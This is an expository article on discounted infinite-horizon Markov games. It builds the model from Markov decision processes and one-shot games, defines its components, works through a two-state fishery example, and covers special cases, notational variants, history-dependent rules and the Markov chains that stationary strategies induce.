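# Discounted Infinite-Horizon Markov Games: Definition, State Transitions and Stationary Strategies under Full Observation

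## The two models that a Markov game combines

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who repeatedly act at the same time in a situation that changes in response to what they do. The part of the situation that matters is called the state. In each round, every player sees the state and picks an action. The state and the actions determine what each player receives and how likely each possible next state is. In the discounted, infinite-horizon version, there is no last round, and later payoffs count for less. In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) list applications in advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing AI, and describe the model as the foundation of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

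A Markov game combines two simpler models, the Markov decision process, in which one person makes decisions in a changing situation, and the one-shot game, in which several people make one decision each. Markov decision processes have a tidier theory than one-shot games, and much of the interest of Markov games lies in how much of that tidiness carries over to them.

### One decision maker: the Markov decision process

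A finite Markov decision process (MDP), as Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, defines it, has these parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each state $s$, a finite set $A(s)$ of actions;
- for each state $s$ and action $a$, a payoff $r(s,a)$, which reinforcement learning calls a reward;
- for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each state $s'$ next;
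- a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states.

The word "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state $s$ and the current action, not on how the process reached $s$.

Since the process never ends, the decision maker needs a way to add up infinitely many payoffs. The usual way is to use a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. A payoff that arrives $t$ rounds from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and the decision maker aims to maximize the expected total $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff of 1 ten rounds from now counts as about 0.35.

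A strategy (a "policy" in reinforcement learning) is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything that has happened so far and may randomise. A stationary strategy uses only the current state, so it prescribes the same behaviour every time the process returns to that state. A pure strategy never randomises.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the largest expected discounted total that any strategy can achieve from state $s$. These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

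$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The bracket is the payoff now plus the discounted worth of wherever the process goes next, on the assumption that the decision maker acts optimally from then on. The best total from $s$ comes from the action that makes the bracket largest. (Neyman multiplies all totals by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the scale of a single round's payoff and changes no comparison between strategies.)

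The equation determines $V^*$ uniquely, even though $V^*$ appears on both sides. Substituting any guess at the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma d$. The map from old guess to new is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Repeating the step from any starting guess, a procedure called value iteration, converges to that fixed point.

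A small case from Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes this concrete. An agent stands in a corridor of three cells and tries each round to step left or right. The step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays put. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1, and after that the agent remains there and earns nothing more. The discount factor is 0.9. From the middle cell, stepping right gives

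$$V^*(M) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V^*(M),$$

so $V^*(M) = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. From the left-hand cell the agent must first reach the middle:

$$V^*(L) = 0.8 \times 0.9 \times V^*(M) + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V^*(L),$$

which gives about 0.857. Stepping left from the middle would be worth only about 0.79, so going right is indeed the better action there. Value iteration that starts from zero everywhere produces 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970 for the middle cell in its first three passes, and 0, 0.576 and 0.783 for the left-hand one.

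In the corridor, "always go right" is a pure stationary strategy. Neyman credits David Blackwell with the general theorem that every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a single pure stationary strategy that does at least as well as every other strategy from every starting state. The other strategies include those that remember the entire past and those that toss coins. The decision maker can find such a strategy by solving the Bellman equation and choosing in each state an action that attains the maximum.

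Randomising between two actions does not help here, because its expected total is an average of their two totals and cannot exceed the larger one. The search can therefore be limited to pure stationary strategies, which are finite in number. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 of them, out of infinitely many strategies overall.

### Several players, one round: the one-shot game

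A one-shot game, also called a normal-form game, has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions. All players choose one action at the same time. The list of their chosen actions is the joint action, and the game assigns each player a payoff for every joint action. With two players, the payoffs fit in a matrix whose rows are one player's actions and whose columns are the other's.

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show a coin. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

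| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Row's best action depends on what Column does, so there is no best action here in the sense that an MDP has one. For each thing Column might do, Row has a best reply, which is a choice that gives Row the highest expected payoff against it. In matching pennies, the best replies form a cycle. If both players show heads, Column prefers to switch to tails. Row then prefers tails too, so Column switches back to heads, and Row follows. In every cell of the table, one of the players prefers to switch.

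The solution is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and each player draws an action from their own distribution independently of the others. Suppose Column shows heads with probability $q$. Row then expects $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. If $q$ is above one half, Row's only best reply is to show heads with certainty, but then Column should never show heads. If $q$ is below one half, the same argument applies with heads and tails swapped. Only $q = 1/2$ is stable, and by the same reasoning Row must also show heads half the time. Both players then expect zero, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

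A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash said that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. Nash mapped each profile to the set of all profiles that counter it, and showed that these sets are convex and that the map has a closed graph. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some profile lies in its own set and is therefore an equilibrium.

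A game that has an equilibrium may have several, and Nash noted that they can give the players different payoffs. In the stag hunt, another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Both hunters would prefer the first equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose between the two.

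Zero-sum games, in which two players' payoffs always add to zero, are free of that ambiguity. One number per cell is enough, say Row's payoff $M(a,b)$ when Row plays $a$ and Column plays $b$. Row can ask how much a mixed strategy $x$ guarantees whatever Column does, and pick the $x$ with the best guarantee. Column can look for the mixed strategy $y$ that holds Row down to the lowest ceiling. The minimax theorem states that the guarantee and the ceiling coincide:

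$$\max_x \min_b \sum_a x(a)\, M(a,b) \;=\; \min_y \max_a \sum_b y(b)\, M(a,b).$$

The common number is the value of the matrix game. According to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, John von Neumann first proved the theorem in 1928. Nash pointed out that for two-player zero-sum games, the theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. All equilibria of such a game therefore give Row the same expected payoff.

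In matching pennies the value is 0. Either pure action guarantees Row only −1, so mixing raises Row's guaranteed expected payoff by 1. Suppose instead that Row wins 3 rather than 1 when both coins show heads, and Column loses 3. If Row shows heads with probability $x$, Row expects $3x - (1-x) = 4x - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2x$ against tails. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $x = 1/3$, and the value is $1/3$. So Row should show heads less often than before, even though Row wins more when both coins show heads. If Row still showed heads half the time, Column would always show tails and Row would average 0. For bigger matrices, the same calculation is a linear program that finds the largest number $v$ for which some mixed strategy has an expected payoff of at least $v$ against every one of the opponent's actions.

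### What is missing from each

An MDP has only one decision-maker. Other agents can be included only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour built into the transition probabilities and payoffs. Littman called this view "solipsistic" in the 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* and tested its consequences in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained two programs with Q-learning, a standard method for learning to act in an MDP, and two with a variant that solves a zero-sum matrix game at each step. All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then fixed each program's strategy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning programs won no games against their challengers, while the other two won 35% and 37.5%. Q-learning looks for a deterministic strategy, and in this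 game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The matrix-game programs should in theory have won as often as they lost, and Littman attributed the shortfall to incomplete training.

In a one-shot game, players act once and collect their payoffs, so nobody has to weigh a gain now against a worse position later. In a repeated game, the same players play the same one-shot game in every round and see what everyone did in earlier rounds. They can make their actions depend on those earlier actions, which gives each player a reason to care how the others will react. But the payoff matrix is the same in every round, so players cannot change it by using up a resource, winning a market or wrecking a machine.

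| | One round | Many rounds, fixed situation | Many rounds, changing situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One player** | a single choice | the same choice again and again | Markov decision process |
| **Several players** | one-shot game | repeated game | Markov game |

The Markov game contains every other model in the table as a special case. It is an MDP when there is only one player. With one state it is a repeated game, and if the discount factor is also zero, so that only the current round counts, it reduces to a one-shot game, as Deng and colleagues observe.

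Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, illustrates the full model with several firms that compete for a market and reconsider their strategies once per period. The game they face in one period depends, with some randomness, on the previous period's game and how they played it. Each firm therefore has to consider both the current game and the position it is likely to be in next, and the discount factor sets their relative weight.

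### Origin and names

The general model is older than the literature on its one-player case. Shapley (1953) introduced it in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version had two players with opposed interests and finitely many states and actions. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, every round had a positive probability of ending play, whatever the players did. This stopping probability took the place of a discount factor and kept expected total payoffs finite. Shapley proved that such a game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies.

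In 1964, two papers published back to back in the same volume of a Hiroshima University journal extended the model to any finite number of players with arbitrary payoffs. Fink assumed finitely many actions and gave each player a separate discount factor. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinite action sets, kept Shapley's stopping probabilities and acknowledged that the proof was close to Fink's. Both showed that an equilibrium in stationary strategies exists. By then the single-player model had become the familiar one, and Fink remarked in closing that with one player the problem is "a well-known dynamic program problem".

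The name "Markov game" was in print before Littman's 1994 paper brought it and the model into reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Homma (1980), for example, used it in *On the Learning Algorithm of 2-Person Zero-Sum Markov Game*. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalled wanting to train a program for a sumo video game and realising that Q-learning would not produce a good strategy, because a player needs some randomness to fool the opponent. Littman learned only later that "stochastic games" was the better-known name, and that Shapley's 1953 results already included the convergence of value iteration, four years before the date Littman gives for the invention of MDPs. Littman had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, but came to think of MDPs as a restriction of Markov games.

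## The components of a discounted Markov game

A Markov game has a separate payoff function for each player, and its transition probabilities depend on what all the players do together. Otherwise its parts are those of an MDP. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, define the finite version in roughly this way:

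- a finite set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ of players;
- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each player $i$ and state $s$, a finite set $A_i(s)$ of actions, with at least one action in it;
- for each player $i$, a stage payoff $r_i(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and every joint action $a$ that is possible there;
- a transition function $p$, which gives the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$;
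- a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$;
- a starting state $s_0$.

A joint action in state $s$ is a list $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ with one action from each player's set $A_i(s)$. Written as a tuple, the game is

$$G = \big(N,\; S,\; (A_i)_{i \in N},\; (r_i)_{i \in N},\; p,\; \gamma,\; s_0\big).$$

The state must contain everything that affects the available actions, the payoffs or the probabilities of the next state. In Littman's soccer game, the state is the square each player occupies and who has the ball. The players cannot share a square, so the four-by-five grid gives $20 \times 19 \times 2 = 760$ states. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) models traffic. Each traveller has an individual state, and payoffs and movements depend on everyone's individual states, so the state of the whole game is the full list of them. With ten travellers and twenty possible positions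 each, there are about ten trillion such lists.

The number of joint actions grows in the same way. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and the definition must include ten payoffs and a probability distribution over next states for each joint action in each state.

As in an MDP, neither $r_i$ nor $p$ depends on the round number or on anything that happened before the current round.

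### One round of play

Round $t$ starts in state $s_t$ and runs as follows:

1. Every player sees $s_t$.
2. Each player $i$ chooses an action from $A_i(s_t)$ without seeing what the others are choosing. Together the choices form the joint action $a_t$.
3. Each player $i$ receives $r_i(s_t, a_t)$.
4. A random draw with probabilities $p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ determines the next state $s_{t+1}$. All players learn the joint action and the new state, and round $t+1$ begins.

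Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* uses this order, and the starting state there is also public knowledge. Player $i$ wants to maximise the expected value of $\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)$.

Players choose their actions simultaneously in step 2. *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) specifies that they also choose independently, so if they randomise, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. For example, if two players each toss a fair coin to choose between two actions, each of the four joint actions occurs a quarter of the time. They cannot arrange for their tosses to match without a shared signal. Simultaneity matters just as much, because in matching pennies Column would win every round instead of half of them if Column could see Row's coin before choosing.

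The transition function can also account for randomness within a round. In Littman's soccer game, both players pick a move at the same time, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. The model does not need a separate step for the order of the moves, because the order only affects how likely each next state is.

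### A two-state fishery

Two players fish the same waters. The stock is either Healthy (H) or Depleted (D), and each season each player either shows restraint (R) or overfishes (O). The table gives the payoffs and transitions, with player 1 first in each pair.

| Joint action | Payoffs in H | Probability that H follows H | Payoffs in D | Probability that H follows D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R | 3, 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
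| R, O | 1, 4 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| O, R | 4, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| O, O | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The next state is either H or D. A healthy stock stays healthy if both players show restraint, has an even chance of collapse if one overfishes, and is certain to collapse if both do. A depleted stock has an even chance of recovery if both players show restraint, and otherwise stays depleted.

In H, overfishing adds 1 to a player's own payoff, whatever the other player does, and subtracts 2 from the other player's. As a single round, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by overfishing, but both get more if both restrain than if both overfish. In D, overfishing still adds 1 to a player's own payoff but does not change the other's payoff this season. Both players therefore get their highest payoff for the round when both overfish, and the only reason to restrain is the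 chance of a healthy stock next season.

Suppose the game starts in H, player 1 restrains and player 2 overfishes. They receive 1 and 4, and the next state, drawn at random, is D. Both then restrain and receive 0, and the stock recovers. In the third season both restrain again and receive 3 each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these three seasons contribute $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 3 = 3.43$ to player 1's total and 6.43 to player 2's.

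Small games of this kind are common in applied work. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* has two players and two states. Cooperation costs the cooperator 1 in both states, but the benefit to the other player depends on the state. The paper's transition vector lists the six probabilities of reaching the better state next, three for each current state. For the fishery, the vector would be $(1, \tfrac12, 0;\ \tfrac12, 0, 0)$, and restraint would have a benefit of 2 in H and 0 in D. The paper assumes that the benefit exceeds the cost in both states, so both are prisoner's dilemmas, and it leaves out discounting. In the two-state example in *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, the payoffs in the second state are a constant multiple of those in the first. No positive constant would turn the fishery's payoffs in H into those in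 D, because the players prefer joint restraint to joint overfishing in H but prefer joint overfishing in D.

### Special cases

Several familiar models are Markov games with one component restricted. The last column of the table shows how to change the fishery to get each one.

| Restriction | Resulting model | Change to the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| $n = 1$ | Markov decision process | Player 2 must always restrain |
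| $S$ has one element | repeated game | The stock stays healthy whatever happens |
| $\gamma = 0$ | separate one-shot games, one for each state | Only this season's payoff counts |
| $n = 2$ and $r_1(s,a) + r_2(s,a) = 0$ for all $s$ and $a$ | zero-sum game | Each player's payoff is their old payoff minus the other's |
| $r_1(s,a) = \dots = r_n(s,a)$ for all $s$ and $a$ | game with identical payoffs | The players pool their payoffs and share them equally |
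| in each state, at most one player has more than one action | turn-based game | Player 1 chooses in H and player 2 in D, while the other must restrain |

In the first row, player 2 is formally in the game but has nothing to decide. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* calls such a player a dummy, and a two-player game with a dummy is an MDP for the other player. If player 2 always restrains, player 1 can take 3 in H and keep the stock safe, or take 4 and risk a collapse. In D, player 1 can take 1, or take nothing and have an even chance of recovery.

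With $\gamma = 0$, the state still changes from round to round, but the players have no reason to take that into account. Both players in the fishery then overfish in both states, since overfishing always adds 1 to a player's current payoff.

If each fishery player cares only about their own original payoff minus the other player's, the game becomes zero-sum. Player 1's payoffs in H are then 0, −3, 3 and 0, in the order of the fishery table, and in D they are 0, −1, 1 and 0.

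Players with identical payoffs have no conflict of interest, but they still make separate decisions. A single planner who chose both actions would face an MDP whose actions are the joint actions. Separate players can keep playing a bad pair of actions because neither gains by changing alone. If they pool their payoffs but both overfish in D, a player who switches to restraint alone can't bring the stock back and only lowers the pool from 2 to 1 that season, whereas the planner could switch both actions at once.

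In a turn-based game, each state with a real choice belongs to one player. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats an MDP as the extreme case, in which the same player owns all of these states. Other classes of game instead restrict whose actions affect the transitions, and can leave every player a real choice in every state.

### Differences in notation

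Papers often define the game slightly differently without changing what it can represent.

Many authors give a player the same actions in every state. Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026) do so "out of notational convenience" in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) notes that its results extend to finite action sets that depend on the state. If the law makes overfishing impossible in D, for example, one can still list O as an action there and give it the same payoffs and transitions as R, so that O and R are two names for one action. In a game written this way, a state is turn-based if the actions of all players but one have no effect on payoffs or transitions, even if those players have several actions.

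A payoff may also depend on the next state, as in Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*. If $R_i(s,a,s')$ is the payoff when action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$r_i(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in S} p(s' \mid s,a)\, R_i(s,a,s')$$

is a stage payoff of the usual form, and it gives the same expected totals. Suppose a lone overfisher in H received 6 if the stock survived the season and 2 if it collapsed. Each has probability one half, so the average is the 4 in the table. The calculation for the corridor in the previous section already used this step.

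This replacement works because the players care only about expected totals. It would lose information for the agents that Bergerot and colleagues study, which estimate the whole distribution of possible returns. Optimistic agents give extra weight to the better outcomes, so they value a certain 4 differently from an even chance of 6 or 2, even though both average 4.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, use costs between 0 and 1, which the players want to minimise. Setting $r_i = 1 - \ell_i$ turns a cost $\ell_i$ into a payoff. The added 1 raises every discounted total by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it does not change how strategies compare. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number also preserves these comparisons, and can be used to fit the fishery's payoffs between 0 and 1. But the added constant must be the same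 in every state. A bonus of 2 in H alone would make a healthy stock more attractive and could change what the players want to do.

The symbol for discounting varies too. Sorin gives round $m$ the weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{m-1}$, counting rounds from $m = 1$, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $1 - \gamma$. Players are therefore patient when $\lambda$ is small, which is the same as $\gamma$ being close to 1.

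Yorulmaz and colleagues fix the starting state, while *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (2026) uses a probability distribution over starting states. A random start can be turned into a fixed one by adding a new starting state in which every player has one action and receives 0, and from which the next state is drawn from the original starting distribution. Everything else then happens one round later, which multiplies all totals by $\gamma$. As long as $\gamma$ is above zero, this does not change which totals are larger.

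The choice of starting state can still affect which profiles count as equilibria. Suppose the fishery starts in D and both players always overfish there. The stock never recovers, and neither player can make it recover by changing strategy alone. Their plans for H therefore don't affect their totals, so the profile can be an equilibrium even if those plans are foolish. Hansen and Nie avoid this by using "Nash equilibrium" without qualification only for profiles that are equilibria from every starting state.

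### Changes to the model itself

Fink's version and *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) use a separate discount factor for each player. The players' interests then need not be opposed, even if their payoffs add to zero in every round. Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has one of 0.5. If player 1 pays player 2 one unit now and gets 1.5 back in the next round, player 1 gains $-1 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 0.35$ and player 2 gains $1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$. In a zero-sum game with a common discount factor, the players cannot both gain.

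To restore a common factor $\gamma$, one would multiply player $i$'s payoff in round $t$ by $(\gamma_i/\gamma)^t$, where $\gamma_i$ is that player's own factor. Payoffs would then depend on the round number, and a game that keeps the round number in its state has infinitely many states.

A discount factor that depends on the state, as in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026), is easier to handle when there are finitely many states and the players share the factor. Suppose the factor is 0.9 in state H and 0.6 in state D. Expected total payoffs stay the same if the factor is 0.9 in both states and the game ends with probability one third after each round in D, since $0.9 \times \tfrac23 = 0.6$. The game ends by moving to an extra state that the players can never leave and where all payoffs are 0. This is Shapley's stopping probability,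 applied only in D.

Allowing infinitely many states or actions is a larger change to the model. With infinitely many actions, even one player in one state may have no best action. If the actions are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and action $k$ gives a payoff of $1 - 1/k$, every action is worse than the next one. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gives conditions that rule this out when there are finitely many states. The usual proof that a stationary equilibrium exists still works if the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the joint action. For example, the possible catches from 0 to 10 tonnes, inclusive, form a compact set of actions.

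When the list of states is infinite, Sorin replaces all states after the first $n$ with a single state that pays 0 and that the players cannot leave. He finds an equilibrium of this finite game, and does this for larger and larger $n$. A suitable limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

If the state can vary continuously, like the exact tonnage of fish, each exact value may have probability zero, so a list of probabilities for single states would not describe the transitions. The transition function in the 2013 paper instead gives the probability that the next state lies in a set $E$, such as "between 800 and 900 tonnes". The sums over next states become integrals, and the definition needs technical conditions to ensure that these integrals are well defined.

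### When payoffs depend on the past

Suppose a regulator fines each player who overfished last season an amount $f$ this season. The fishery game as defined cannot include this rule. Consider a season that begins in H and in which both players restrain. Player 1 should receive 3 if both players also restrained the season before, but $3 - f$ if player 1 alone overfished then and the stock happened to survive. The state and the joint action are the same in both cases, so no function $r_1(s,a)$ can give both payoffs.

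The remedy is to put the missing information into the state. Let the new state be a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the condition of the stock and $b$ is last season's joint action. The new payoffs and transitions are

$$r_i'\big((s,b),a\big) = \begin{cases} r_i(s,a) - f & \text{if } b_i = \mathrm{O}, \\ r_i(s,a) & \text{if } b_i = \mathrm{R}, \end{cases}$$

$$p'\big((s',a) \mid (s,b),a\big) = p(s' \mid s,a),$$

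and all other transitions have probability zero. The stock changes as before, and the current joint action becomes the second half of the next state. Two stock conditions and four joint actions give eight pairs, though the game can never reach H with last action O, O, because joint overfishing always leads to D. The game can start in (H, RR) or (D, RR), so that nobody owes a fine in the first season.

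The offender will have to pay this fine whatever happens, and a fine of $f$ next season is worth $\gamma f$ today, so one could subtract $\gamma f$ from the offender's payoff in the season of the offence and keep the original two states. The discounted totals would be identical, although the fine would be counted one season early.

No such shortcut exists if the regulator instead suspends licences, so that a player who overfished last season must restrain this season. In the enlarged game, player $i$'s action set in state $(s,b)$ is {R} if $b_i$ is O and {R, O} otherwise. The original game cannot represent this rule, because player $i$'s action set in H would have to be {R} after some histories and {R, O} after others.

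A rule that looks back $k$ seasons needs at most $2 \times 4^k$ states, which is 2,048 for five seasons and over two million for ten. Often the state can hold a summary of the history instead. For example, if a player loses the licence for good after three offences, the state needs only the stock and each player's number of offences, from 0 to 3, however long ago they took place. That gives $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ states. If a fine grows with every offence ever committed, the state needs a count with no upper limit.

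Calendar effects work the same way. Sorin mentions models in which the transition probabilities depend on the round. If they follow the four seasons of the year, the state can include the season and the game stays finite. Yorulmaz and colleagues define games with a fixed last round by giving each round its own set of states. Such a game becomes infinite-horizon if the last round leads to a state that the players cannot leave and where every payoff is zero. In principle, the state can be the entire history. Any dependence on the past then fits the definition, but there are infinitely many states and the game may never visit the same one twice.

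Enlarging the state also changes which strategies are stationary. The strategy "restrain if the other player restrained last season, and otherwise overfish" depends on memory in the original fishery, but it is stationary in the enlarged game because it depends only on the current state. This is true even if $f = 0$ and the payoffs are exactly those of the original game, so whether a strategy is stationary depends partly on how the modeller describes the state.

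## How joint actions move the state

The transition function gives the probabilities for one step. What happens over many rounds also depends on how the players choose their actions.

### The Markov property

For every history $s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t$ and joint action $a_t$ that can occur,

$$\Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = p(s' \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is the Markov property. Anyone who knows the current state and joint action learns nothing more about the next state from the earlier history. If one player overfishes a healthy stock, the stock has an even chance of collapsing, whether it recovered last season or thirty seasons ago. Neyman notes that the right-hand side does not involve the strategies, so the property holds even if the players base their actions on the entire history.

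The current state may not be enough to predict the next one unless the joint action is also known. Suppose the fishery starts in D and both players restrain there. After each recovery, both restrain in the first healthy season and overfish in the second. An observer who sees only the stock will see that a first healthy season always leads to another, and that a second always leads to a collapse. This dependence on the past comes entirely from the players, since the transition function has not changed.

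The word "Markov" also describes strategies. Lecture notes from MIT call a policy Markovian if it depends only on the current state and the time, so every stationary policy is Markovian. The definition of a Markov game does not require players to use Markovian or stationary policies.

### The chain that a stationary profile induces

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. When all players use stationary strategies, the states of a Markov game form a Markov chain.

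Let $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ be the probability that player $i$'s stationary strategy gives to action $a_i$ in state $s$. The players randomise independently, so in state $s$ the joint action $a$ has probability $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s) \times \dots \times \pi_n(a_n \mid s)$, whatever happened earlier. The next state is then $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all joint actions gives

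$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_{a} \Big[ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \Big]\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

which is the formula that Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use for $n$ players. These numbers form a matrix with one row and one column for each state. Row $s$ depends only on what the players do in $s$, so a player who changes plans for D alters only the row for D. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, shows by induction that the $t$-th power of the matrix contains the probabilities for $t$ rounds ahead. The matrix therefore also determines how likely each stage payoff is in each future round, and hence every player's expected discounted total.

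Suppose each fishery player restrains with probability $p$ in H (here $p$ is just a number) and both always overfish in D. Starting from H, both restrain with probability $p^2$, and the stock then stays healthy. Exactly one overfishes with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the stock then survives half the time. If both overfish, it collapses. The probability that H follows H is therefore

$$p^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2p(1-p) = p^2 + p(1-p) = p.$$

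From D, the stock never recovers. With the states in the order H, D, the matrix and its powers are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^t = \begin{pmatrix} p^t & 1-p^t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $p = 0.9$, a healthy stock is still healthy ten seasons later with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The healthy spell lasts ten seasons on average, including the first.

If each player independently restrains in D with probability $q$, the stock recovers from D with probability $q^2/2$ each season. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 1$, the stock keeps moving between H and D and is healthy in five sixths of all seasons in the long run. In Vrieze's terms, H and D then form one ergodic class, which is a set of states that the chain never leaves and within which it keeps returning to every state. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0$, the only ergodic class is D, and H is transient, meaning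 that the chain eventually leaves it for good. With $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, each state is its own ergodic class, so the chain stays in the state where it starts.

### How one player's transitions depend on the others

Now let player 1 restrain in H with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$. The probability that H follows H is

$$xy + \tfrac12 x(1-y) + \tfrac12 (1-x)y = \frac{x+y}{2}.$$

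If player 2 always restrains in H, the stock is certain to stay healthy when player 1 restrains and has a one-half chance of staying healthy when player 1 overfishes. If player 2 always overfishes, these probabilities fall to one half and zero. Player 1 therefore cannot work out how an action affects the stock without knowing player 2's strategy. If player 1 estimates these probabilities from past seasons while player 2 is changing strategy, the estimates may be out of date before they are accurate.

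In D, let $x$ and $y$ again be the probabilities of restraint. The stock recovers with probability $xy/2$, since both players must restrain. For a fixed $y$, this probability is linear in $x$. With $y = \tfrac12$, for example, it rises from 0 to $\tfrac14$ as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. It is not linear in $x$ and $y$ together. If both players move from never restraining to always restraining, the recovery probability goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, but halfway, at $x = y = \tfrac12$, it is $\tfrac18$ rather than the $\tfrac14$ that linearity would give.

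Each entry of every induced matrix $P_\pi$ is linear in any one player's mixed action when the others' are fixed, because each term in its formula contains one probability from each player. Such a function is called multilinear. In H, the products cancel, leaving the average of $x$ and $y$.

Over several rounds, the state probabilities are no longer linear even in a single player's action probabilities. Suppose the stock starts healthy, and player 2 restrains in H and overfishes in D. If player 1 tosses a coin once to decide whether to restrain for ever or overfish for ever, the stock is still healthy two seasons later with probability $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac58$. If player 1 tosses a new coin each season, the probability is $(\tfrac34)^2 = \tfrac{9}{16}$. The probability that the stock is healthy after one season is the same either way, but the two-season probability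 involves products of transition matrix entries.

### Rational data and rational solutions

These products affect what kind of numbers a solution contains. A solution here means values and optimal strategies in a zero-sum game, or an equilibrium in a general-sum one. A class of games has the ordered field property if some solution must be rational whenever all payoffs, transition probabilities and the discount factor are rational. Vrieze's *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes* defines the property more generally, requiring the solution to lie in the same ordered field as the data. An ordered field is an ordered number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rationals.

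We can write a rational solution exactly and may be able to compute it in finitely many arithmetic steps, but we generally have to approximate an irrational one. Vrieze thinks approximation is harmless when payoffs are discounted but can do harm when players care about long-run averages. In the fishery, if both players overfish in D and always restrain in H, a healthy stock stays healthy and gives each player an average of 3. If they instead restrain in H with probability 0.999, the stock eventually collapses and the average falls to 1.

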